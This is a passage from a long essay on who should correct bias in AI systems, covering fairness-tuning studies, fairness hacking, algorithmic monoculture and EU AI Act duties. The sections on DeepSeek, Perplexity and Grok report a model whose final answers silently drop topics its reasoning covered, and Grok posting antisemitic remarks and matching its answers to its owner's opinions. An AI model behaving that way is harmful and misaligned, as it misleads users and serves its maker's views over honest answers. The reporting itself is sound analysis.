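One measure Taka and colleagues used was the parity ratio, the lowest group approval rate divided by the highest. Under the four-fifths rule, it should be at least 0.8. Pooled feedback hardly changed the ratio. When they used only the "unfair" marks, it rose from 0.76 to 0.77 for gender, from 0.65 to 0.68 for marital status and from 0.46 to 0.47 for age. Gaps in approval among applicants who would repay narrowed a little more, by 7% on average across the methods of pooling. Accuracy fell slightly, from 66.6% to 65.0% at worst.

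The individual models varied much more. About a quarter of the participants made the parity ratio for gender worse, and most of these also worsened it for marital status and age. Some people's feedback improved no measure for any of the three characteristics. Taka and colleagues found no link between these results and the participants' age, gender or ethnicity, although 58 people may be too few to reveal one. A bank therefore could not assume that a demographically mixed panel would cancel out its members' mistakes.

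Of the 49 participants who adjusted any weights, 39 changed the weight on owning a car, cutting it by 63% on average. Those who adjusted the weight on income or home ownership roughly quadrupled it. Taka and colleagues think that many were judging whether applicants could afford the loan. That is a sensible question for a lender, but the participants had been asked to make the model fair, and they built their own views about lending into it.

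These participants never saw what their feedback did. In a second study, 66 people worked through a different set of 100 applications. After each piece of feedback, the program retrained the model and updated a display of the parity ratio and one other fairness measure for gender, age and marital status. Participants could undo their last change if they disliked the effect. The table gives the parity ratios after Taka and colleagues pooled everyone's feedback.

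| Characteristic | Before | Pooled "unfair" marks | Pooled marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

When the pool included weights, the model became less equal on all three characteristics. The ratio for age fell furthest, and the ratio for gender dropped below four-fifths. (Taka and colleagues write that gender stayed above 0.8, which is true only of the middle column.)

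The participants do not seem to have intended to disadvantage an age group. The 44 people who adjusted the weight on age changed it by less than 2% on average. But the 27 who adjusted property ownership more than doubled its weight, and younger applicants are less likely to own property. This may explain part of the fall, though Taka and colleagues did not test it.

Whether the fall counts as added bias depends on what the participants were aiming for. Before they started, 31 of the 66 said that fairness meant treating people the same whether or not the law protects them. Another 25 said that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged, which is what the parity ratio measures. Nine said that similar people should get similar treatment.

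For the 31, Taka and colleagues added another test, which changes an applicant's gender, marital status or age in the record and checks whether the decision stays the same. On age, the model scored 0.85 out of 1 both before and after the pooled changes to marks and weights. The largest group of participants had achieved almost nothing by their own standard, and the model had become much worse by the standard of the next largest group.

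Results for individual models were again mixed. On average, the edits lowered the parity ratio for age by 6% to 7%, making the models less fair between age groups by that measure. The same edits improved the other measure on the display by 5% to 7% for age. That measure averages the gaps between groups in approval rates for good borrowers and for bad borrowers.

This is weak evidence about organisations. The participants were paid volunteers from a recruitment website, many felt rushed, and none would have to answer to a rejected applicant. Everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same few, and the pooled data may have contained contradictory marks. A bank's own staff would know more about lending and could spend weeks on the task. Unlike the volunteers, they would also share an employer with an interest in the answer.

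### When half the tuners make it worse

Pooling worked better in an earlier study. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, gave 388 people a model trained on 1,000 real loan decisions. Training had widened the gap in approval rates between foreigners and citizens. The rate for foreigners was 0.854 of the rate for citizens in the original decisions, but only 0.718 in the model's. The researchers did not tell participants what was wrong. Pooling the new weights that 230 participants suggested raised the ratio to 0.814, just above four-fifths.

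Individually, 115 of the 230 raised the ratio, to an average of 0.91, and the other 115 lowered it, to an average of 0.63. An organisation that gave the job to one of them at random would have had an even chance of making the model worse.

It would also have had trouble seeing why. The two halves differed in the weights they gave to credit risk, type of loan and joint mortgages, but not significantly in the weight they gave to nationality. So a tuner could leave nationality alone, change how the model treats different loans in a way that looks reasonable, and unintentionally shut out more foreigners. No test of the tuner's attitudes would catch this. A display of the ratio might, but Taka and colleagues' participants had one and their pooled result still got worse.

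The make-up of the panel also affected whether the model met the four-fifths rule. Nakao and colleagues grouped participants by how their countries score on six cultural dimensions, such as tolerance of uncertainty. Every group's pooled weights improved the model. The ratio met the rule at 0.888 with weights from people whose countries tolerate uncertainty least, but missed it at 0.792 with weights from those whose countries score highest on long-term orientation. National averages are a poor guide to individuals, and 345 of the 388 participants came from Europe, so these particular dimensions may not explain the difference.

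### A slider that works in both directions

A tuner may also intend to discriminate. Ghai and Mueller (2022), in *D-BIAS*, built a tool that draws a dataset as a network of arrows, each of which stands for an influence of one column on another. An arrow might run from gender to marital status, and another from marital status to income. The user decides which arrows are unfair and weakens or deletes them, and the program generates a new dataset to match. For a column y with a single arrow leading into it, from column x, the new value before rescaling is

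new y = αβx + (1 − α)βr + ε

Here β is the strength of the influence the program estimated from the data, r is a random value drawn to resemble x, and ε is a constant. The user sets α with a slider from 0 to 2. At 1 the arrow keeps its estimated strength, at 0 random values replace its influence, and at 2 its influence doubles.

In a sample of American census records, 12% of women and 31% of men earned more than $50,000. Ghai and Mueller reduced this gap from 19 percentage points to 6 by deleting three arrows that led from gender. They then used the tool to widen the gap. After they doubled the arrows from gender to marital status and from marital status to income, 1% of women and 38% of men in the new dataset earned more than $50,000. A user can download either dataset with the same button, and anyone who later trained a model on the second might not know that somebody had widened the gap.

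Ghai and Mueller also asked ten people, eight of them graduate students, to compare their hand-operated tool with an automatic one, which was set up to match the best results the hand-operated tool could achieve. The participants found the hand-operated tool harder to use, but they trusted it more and felt more accountable for the outcome. One said, "It feels like I have a say." The automatic tool's results were at least as good, so the extra trust must have come from seeing how the correction worked and taking part in it, and people who trust a correction because they made it are poorly placed to find its faults.

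Two of the ten worried about what a biased user might do. Ghai and Mueller agree that putting a person in charge is "a double edged sword" and recommend choosing that person responsibly. They add that the tool's logs make it possible to hold the user to account. The logs show every arrow the user changed, which is more than most organisations could produce, but someone other than the user has to read them for that to happen.

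### Experts with a fixed target

Tuners did better when they were experts and someone else had set the goal. In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025) asked 35 healthcare workers to correct a medical dataset that had too few records for some kinds of patient. One score on the screen was a group's record count divided by the largest group's, so a group with 150 records scored 0.3 if the largest had 500. Participants had up to 30 minutes to generate artificial records for the small groups, correct any that looked medically implausible, and retrain the prediction model.

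Of the 35 participants, 31 improved the scores and none made them worse. Adding records to a small group almost has to raise its score, so the effect on accuracy is better evidence. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.1% for 24 participants and did not fall for anyone. On average, participants also did better than an automatic procedure. Those who gained accuracy had made more corrections to diagnostic measurements, where the program seems to have made more of its errors. Supporters of local correction say deployers have this kind of specialist knowledge.

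The tuners' backgrounds still affected the result. Physicians generated records across all kinds of variables. Nurses paid less attention to diagnostic measurements, and a mixed group that included paramedics and medical researchers paid less attention to lifestyle. Overall data quality also fell, mainly because the columns became more strongly correlated.

Participants in the loan studies each brought their own definition of fairness, whereas in this study the researchers had defined the problem and participants contributed what they knew about patients. This is close to a compromise between the two sides of the dispute, because local people work to a shared standard.

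### Choosing the measure

Within a company, the people who tune a model often also choose how to measure its bias. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The practitioners struggled to choose performance measures and groups of people to compare. They often had little contact with those affected or with experts in the field, and business pressures led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. The case for local correction relies on the tuner's knowledge of the local setting, but the tuner may be an engineer working to a deadline who has never met the people affected.

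An organisation that chooses its own fairness measure can pick one that makes its model look fair. Meding and Hagendorff call this fairness hacking, by analogy with researchers who run many statistical tests and publish only the one that worked. A company might leave a characteristic on which its model does badly out of the fairness test, or try several fairness measures and report only the best result.

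A lender that adopted Taka and colleagues' pooled model with the new weights could truthfully advertise that its decisions now depended less on an applicant's marital status, since the score on that test had risen from 0.92 to 0.94. It would not have to mention that the parity ratio for age had fallen from 0.68 to 0.53.

When Ghai and Mueller corrected a dataset on reoffending, the gap in false-positive rates between racial groups fell from 16.9 points to 1.6, but the gap in how often each group received the positive label fell only from 12.1 to 11.1. Ghai and Mueller published both measures, but a vendor could make the same correction look like a near-complete fix or a very small one by quoting only one of them.

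A central body could fix the measure of bias in advance, so deployers would not be tempted to choose one that suits them. A developer that writes its own standard still faces that temptation, as AI companies did when they defined political bias for themselves.

### Perplexity and the censored topics

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, which avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors. In 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity corrected the model.

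DeepSeek suppressed information on some topics. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an audit in which the model returned an error message or an empty reply on 12 topics. On another 72, about 11% of the rest, its written reasoning used the key words of the question but its final answer contained none of them. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and historical events. The audit detected no censorship on science and technology.

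Perplexity's announcement of 18 February 2025, reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*, called its retrained model "uncensored, unbiased, and factual". According to eWeek, Perplexity had a team of experts identify about 300 sensitive topics. It then retrained the model on prompts about them (40,000, according to *R1dacted*, 2025). eWeek gives the example of a user asking how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original model restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction, while the retrained model gave a financial analysis that covered the risk of Chinese retaliation. The second reply is more useful to someone asking about shares, whatever their politics.

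It is harder to say whether the new model is "unbiased". Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples that the company compiled itself. Human raters and AI judges measured how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. This is a good test of censorship, but it would not detect a model that answered every question with a slant. The topics also came from one government's list of forbidden subjects, so the retraining did not target questions that an American company might find awkward. None of this shows that R1 1776 has an American slant, but Perplexity's test was not designed to find one.

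Perplexity chose the problem, made the change and judged the result itself, and outsiders found a fault it had missed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two copies of a 70-billion-weight version of the model, one stored at 16-bit precision and the other compressed to 8 bits to save memory. The compressed copy refused to discuss ten groups of topics that the other would discuss, and it would not explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service ran the compressed copy, although its staff had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. Customers were therefore getting some of the censorship that Perplexity believed it had removed.

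One organisation's correction can also spread to others. Perplexity started as a deployer of R1 and became a developer when it published the retrained weights as R1 1776. Anyone who builds on that model inherits Perplexity's choice of 300 topics, probably without having seen the list.

### Grok and its maker

A developer can put its own views into a model too. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and tighten its review of changes to them.

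Two months later, Grok's published prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

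Users also noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. xAI explained that when the model was asked what it thought, it looked up what the company or Musk had said so that its answer would match. If that explanation is right, the owner's views could enter the answers without anyone writing an instruction to include them.

Most of these incidents involved prompts, so they are poor evidence about how firmly bias becomes fixed in a representation. xAI could withdraw a bad instruction within hours, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The incidents do show that having a single tuner at the source does not protect against that tuner's opinions. In each case, people outside the company were the first to draw attention to the problem, which they could do because Grok's answers were public.

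### Local tuners or unchecked tuners?

The objection therefore applies to anyone who picks the problem, makes the change and judges the result alone. The inventors of hard debiasing decided to let "hostess" keep its gender before they released their corrected embedding, so everyone who downloads it inherits that decision.

Local tuning is riskier in one respect, because outsiders can test a developer's release but not a recruitment agency's private copy. A small agency may also have only one person who understands the tool. The agency could reduce the risk and still decide what counts as bias by writing down its measure before making any edits, then having someone else score words that the tuner did not select. In Powell and colleagues' demonstration, a colleague who looked up "physics" after the second adjustment would have found the problem in seconds.

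There is very little evidence on whether a tuner's assumptions become entrenched over the years. Participants in the loan and healthcare studies worked for about half an hour, and none of the researchers followed an edited model into later systems. Experiments on bias transfer suggest that the answer depends on how people use the representation. Fine-tuning largely overwrote Steed and colleagues' correction to a model's word vectors, and it might overwrite a tuner's mistake just as easily. But a search tool that uses the edited vectors directly would keep the mistake until somebody noticed it.

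A proper test would be to give several teams copies of the same embedding, let each correct its copy, and compare the systems built on them a few years later. The Navigator already stores the old and new vectors for every adjustment, so its users could start collecting the data now.

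## One shared error or many separate ones

If one recruitment agency tunes its embedding badly, the applicants it wrongly rejects can try another agency, but this does not help them if every agency uses the same faulty embedding to rank applicants. Supporters of local correction can therefore also argue that an error in a uniform standard would affect every organisation that follows it.

Suppose five employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified candidate. If they share one model, they all wrongly reject the same people, so a qualified candidate has a 20% chance of being rejected by all five. If their errors are independent, that chance is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. Out of 10,000 qualified candidates, all five employers would reject 2,000 with a shared model and about three with independent errors.

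Both arrangements produce 10,000 wrong rejections in total. With the shared model, 2,000 people receive five each and the other 8,000 receive none, while with independent errors about 6,700 people receive at least one. An auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find a 20% error rate at each under either arrangement, and so could not tell the two apart.

Employers can share a standard without sharing a model. Five employers can all follow the four-fifths rule with five different screening tools, and each may reject different people. The argument therefore applies mainly to a single corrected release that every employer uses to rank candidates. But a gap in a shared rule affects everyone who follows it, so if the rule leaves out caste, none of the five employers has to check for it.

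### A better model and worse hires

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of hiring even without a comparable disaster, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

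In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Nobody can see the candidates' true value, so each firm relies on an imperfect ranking from either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The two evaluators make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

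Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the evaluators are, there can be a more accurate algorithm that each firm prefers whatever the other does, although both would hire better people if neither used it. The proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better, on average, than the second choice on that list.
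- A firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, and so was more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

If the algorithm is only as accurate as the evaluators, the first condition means that a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where that firm does equally well with either. The firm would then lose nothing by returning to its evaluator, and by the second condition it would gain if its rival did the same. Both firms would therefore be better off without the algorithm. If the algorithm improves very slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if neither used it.

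In this invented example, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm 59.8%. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the models Kleinberg and Raghavan consider. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

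| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 1.236 each, when they could have had 1.241. They do worse because the second firm has to take the person the algorithm ranked second, even if that ranking is wrong, instead of independently assessing the people the first firm passed over.

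The loss is less than half a percent, but the example also shows that letting each deployer choose does not guarantee variety, since both firms chose freely and ended up with the same tool.

### When arbitrary treatment becomes a wrong

The more common worry is about the people a shared algorithm rejects. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, call this the most prominent objection to monoculture and credit it to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors.

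Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that a single arbitrary rejection wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is bad at business, but applicants have no right to an employer who pursues her own interests sensibly. (Rejecting people for their race does wrong them, because it is discrimination, whether or not it is arbitrary.)

Creel and Hellman's verdict changes when one system applies the same arbitrary rule across a whole sector. For example, a lending model's training data might include only a few graduates of a certain college, all of whom happened to default. If most banks use that model, later graduates may find it hard to borrow anywhere. Exclusion on this scale limits a person's life so much that it needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Creel and Hellman add that even a rule that serves the lenders well may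 not be justified if the exclusion is severe enough.

A model can misjudge people while meeting demographic parity or equalised odds, because those people may come from every group. A central standard that only compares groups would not protect them.

Creel and Hellman's remedy is to keep several models that are about equally accurate and pick one at random for each decision. This helps only people whom at least one of the models would accept. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that structural biases can lead all the equally good models to rate some qualified people as risky.

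### Counting the people every system fails

Outcome homogenisation is the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure it:

homogenisation = share of people every system fails ÷ share expected if the failures were independent

A score of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. The five employers with a shared model would score 20% ÷ 0.032%, or 625.

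Bommasani and colleagues used the score to test whether sharing training data makes systems fail the same people. They trained three models on American census records to predict whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models were trained either on the same people's records or on separate random samples. They ran a similar test on German credit records. Sharing records generally raised the score, with some exceptions, but hardly changed the models' error rates. In the census data, the overlap in failures was clearer for individuals than for racial groups, whose scores stayed near 1.

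In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared three commercial systems on each of 11 datasets. The systems came from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The table shows one dataset for each type of task. Its figures for independent errors are calculated from the three systems' error rates.

| Task | Error rate of the best system | All three wrong, if errors were independent | All three wrong, observed |
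|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in faces (FER+) | 15.6% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Recognising spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Judging whether reviews are positive (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

In each of these rows, the other two systems also failed on more than 40% of the best system's errors, so switching supplier would often not have helped.

Later improvements did little to fix the errors that all three systems shared. When one system improved, these shared errors made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's review classifier corrected 78 shared errors but made 78 new errors on cases the other two systems already got wrong.

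Human decisions overlap too. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatology models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models' did. But only the models' overlap varied with skin tone. The two models failed together on images of the darkest skin 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, and on images of the lightest skin 1.5 points less often.

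### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice would give 33%. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

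Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If every firm uses the same model, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms used a mix of models, the figure was about 20%, and if each firm chose independently at random, it would be about 0.3%. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview, but still far more than independent choices would. Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

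These comparisons may overstate how much models copy one another's mistakes, because some questions are hard for every model. For example, two models might always answer the same 60% of questions correctly and guess independently on the other 40%, with a one-in-two chance of being right. Each is then 80% accurate, and multiplying their error rates suggests that both will be wrong on 4% of the questions. The actual figure is 10%, even though neither model influences the other.

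Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) allowed for difficulty in this way in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, and most of the excess correlation disappeared, with some turning slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, questions that all of them got wrong looked hard, and the models seemed unrelated. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models, which could answer some of those questions. The researchers say they can't tell whether the models share few errors or are so alike that the method can't detect the errors they share.

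Toups and colleagues point out that the distinction hardly matters to a rejected applicant, because someone whose application is hard for every system to assess is still out of work. It matters more for choosing a remedy. If a résumé leaves out something important, adding another model will not help, but phoning the applicant might.

A second run of the same model is a poor substitute for an independent opinion. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of separate runs of the same model. Ten such runs are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68)). If an agency has its screening model review its own rejections, the model will therefore probably repeat most of its mistakes.

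### Someone still gets the job

Hedden and Raghavan mainly reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. In the five-employer example, the number of jobs isn't fixed, because every employer can accept as many candidates as it likes. If each employer has a single vacancy and they share a ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. Separate rankings can also leave someone without a job, since a candidate whom all five employers rank second is not hired if each has a different favourite.

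This reply leaves open whether a shared algorithm or a mix is more likely to exclude a whole group. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one is sure to exclude the group it puts there, while a mix might not. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mix could. They don't think either case is obviously more realistic.

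The reply also works only where one person's loss is another's gain. If no voice assistant understands someone's accent, nobody else gets a better assistant as a result. If every diagnostic system misses a patient's tumour, no other patient benefits. The five-employer calculation fits these cases better than it fits hiring.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with fixed vacancies and found some advantages when firms shared a single model. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because the same people received many offers and could choose among them. Sending more applications also made less difference. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job under a shared model, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. The smaller difference helps applicants who don't have the time or money to apply everywhere.

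Employers may not lose much either. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in the kind of market it studies, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan also simulated a shared ranking that averaged every firm's separate estimates. It produced better hires than separate rankings or an ordinary shared one, although they concede that collecting the estimates may be impractical. A standards body could use the idea more easily by collecting the faults that individual deployers find and adding them to one shared test.

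### What many standards cost

If two agencies recruit for the same nursing post but correct the gender association of "nurse" differently, an applicant named Mary may make one shortlist and miss the other with the same résumé. She can't tell which correction counted against her, and rewording her résumé for one agency could hurt her chances at the other. If one agency reports a WEAT score and the other a ratio of selection rates, nobody can tell from those figures which treats applicants more fairly.

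Separate standards can also hide the exclusion they are supposed to prevent. Toups and colleagues note that an employer usually can't see other employers' decisions, so it may not know that somebody has been rejected everywhere. No single employer is responsible for that result either. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to trace and remove when employers share a ranking, because hiring depends directly on one algorithm. If they use many rankings, the result can even depend on which firm hires first.

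A shared error is also easier to correct once someone finds it. Raman and colleagues report that well-publicised audits have occasionally led companies to change models already in use. If thousands of customers use a model through the company's servers, one change reaches them all.

But a shared error can be harder to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when several systems fail together, the result can look like genuine agreement. If five employers using the same tool found that they had all rejected the same candidate, they would probably take their agreement as confirmation. If one of them had used a different tool and shortlisted her, the others would have had a reason to look again.

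Variety can also help people learn which approach works best. In one of Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, people took turns choosing between two options and always picked the one with the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, an unlucky start could lead them all to abandon the better option permanently. Society identified the better option more often when separate groups kept separate records. Similarly, if every deployer adopts the same definition of bias, they might never find out whether another would have worked better. But somebody has to compare the results of different definitions, which is difficult without a common measure.

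### What deployers share when they edit the same model

Local correction makes deployers' errors less alike only to the extent that it changes those errors. Deployers who start from the same base model still share everything they leave unedited, and that model's biases can survive adaptation.

Suppose the five employers each adjust their own copy of one model. The part they all leave unchanged causes all five to wrongly reject the same 10% of qualified candidates. Each employer's own adjustments then wrongly reject one in nine of the rest, independently of the others. Each employer still wrongly rejects 20% of qualified candidates, but just over 10% are now rejected by all five. Making half of each employer's errors independent has halved the number of people shut out everywhere, but that number is still more than 300 times what it would be if all the errors were independent.

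The number of weights a deployer changes poorly predicts how many errors it still shares with other deployers. Bommasani and colleagues adapted RoBERTa to four text-classification tasks in three ways. Training only a new final layer, which left the whole original model unchanged, produced the most overlap in failures. Full fine-tuning and a method that left 99.92% of the original weights unchanged reduced the overlap by about the same amount. The four tasks used texts by different people, so this test could compare only how the systems treated men and women as groups.

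More surprisingly, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on photographs of celebrities shared more errors than models adapted from a shared base. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of one small dataset, while the shared base had been trained on far more varied images. If so, agencies that built their own models from the same public résumés might share more errors than agencies that adapted one large model.

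At the other extreme, Kim and colleagues found two Llama models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. One appears to be a version of the other with image input added, a large change that left its mistakes on text questions almost unchanged.

The evidence is mixed on whether changing the prompt increases diversity. Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models and found that they resemble one another, but that varying the prompt produces some diversity. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, studied how varied a single model's answers are and found, for example, that a model may write only positive reviews of a book that divided its readers. According to Kim and colleagues, changing the prompt or the randomness of the output did not solve this.

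None of these experiments had several deployers correct the same model for bias and then compared whom each one rejected. The overlap in rejections would presumably depend on how much their corrections differed. Five Indian agencies might all weaken the link between "nurse" and "she" without considering caste, and they would then keep rejecting the same applicants because of their surnames.

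## How laws, contracts and proposals divide the decision

Agencies that adapt the same model are less likely to overlook caste if someone has a duty to look for it. Laws on AI mostly create duties of this kind. They specify who must look for bias, who can inspect the results and who pays when something goes wrong, but they rarely specify who may define bias.

### Europe puts the duty on whoever makes the hiring system

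The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by their use. It classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit as high-risk, so its high-risk rules cover the recruitment agency in the opening example. They probably don't cover the library's search suggestions or the bank's letter sorter, although all three use the same embedding.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to examine its data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to correct them. The Act does not specify whether to use demographic parity or equalised odds, but the text of *Article 10* on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers the provider's assumptions about what its data "are supposed to measure and represent". An employer that treats past managers' ratings as a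 measure of ability would have to state that assumption, on which the "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal" views disagree.

A deployer has lighter duties under Article 26. It must assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor the system's performance and tell applicants that it is in use. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

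Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. The table applies these rules to the recruitment agency.

| What the agency does | Its role | Who must examine the data for bias |
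|---|---|---|
| Uses a bought screening system as intended | Deployer | The vendor |
| Turns on a correction that the vendor planned and assessed | Deployer | The vendor |
| Makes its own correction, and this counts as a substantial modification | Provider of the changed system | The agency |
| Builds its own résumé ranker on a downloaded embedding | Provider | The agency |
| Sets up a general chatbot to screen résumés | Provider, because it changed the purpose | The agency |

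The Act therefore lets a deploying organisation correct bias itself, but an organisation that does so may take on a provider's full duties. A small agency that finds a gap between groups might leave it uncorrected to avoid those duties. A vendor can reduce this risk by planning for corrections in advance, but the vendor then also decides how much its customers can change with less risk of taking on those duties.

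An agency that becomes a provider may be held responsible for training text it has never seen. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, addresses this by requiring the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a chatbot company could avoid these duties by adding a sentence to its terms.

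Suppliers of components must also agree in writing what information and access they will give the provider of a high-risk system. This rule exempts free, open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. A word embedding is presumably too limited to count as a general-purpose model, so the rule would not require its developer to help an agency that downloads it for free.

A provider or deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The fine doesn't go to the applicant. She can complain to a regulator and, for some decisions, demand an explanation from the deployer, but she has to rely on other laws to get compensation.

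### Later deadlines and wider access to sensitive data

The European Union has delayed the high-risk rules for hiring and lending systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

The rules apply to a system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor that released a biased résumé ranker in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside the rules by leaving it unchanged, and redesigning it to remove the bias might bring it under them.

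The Omnibus also made it easier for deployers to measure bias. An agency needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, but European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. It does not restrict data on sex or age in the same way. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such restricted data to detect and correct bias. The European Union has extended this permission to deployers, and to other AI systems and models, because a deployer's own actions can also cause bias.

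The agency may use this data only if no other data would work, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit access, keep records of why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It can't pass the data to anyone else. These conditions protect applicants' privacy, but they make two of the problems in earlier sections harder to study. Five agencies could not pool their data to see whether they were all rejecting the same people, and an agency that had deleted its data might need to collect more to check whether its correction had lasted.

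The permission also creates no duty, so a deployer that would rather not know about a gap need not measure it unless another law requires it.

The Omnibus lets national bodies that enforce equality law request documents created under the Act. They apply to the authority that supervises AI systems, which can demand the documents from the provider or the deployer. This gives outsiders a useful check only if someone has created the documents.

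Before using a high-risk system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's rights. This duty covers public bodies, private companies providing public services, and most organisations that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance. It generally does not cover private recruitment agencies. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire for these assessments.

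### The unfinished European standard on bias

The Act leaves the technical details to standards, which the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write. Their *European standards supporting the AI Act* lists prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems, which could become the central definition of bias that supporters of a common standard want. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but the Commission's research centre, the JRC, explains that a system built to one gets a legal presumption of conformity once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal.

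Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the draft opened for public comment in October 2026. The same month, the EU cited its first standard under the Act, which covers quality management. The standard on bias has several stages left, so companies preparing for December 2027 are still working without it.

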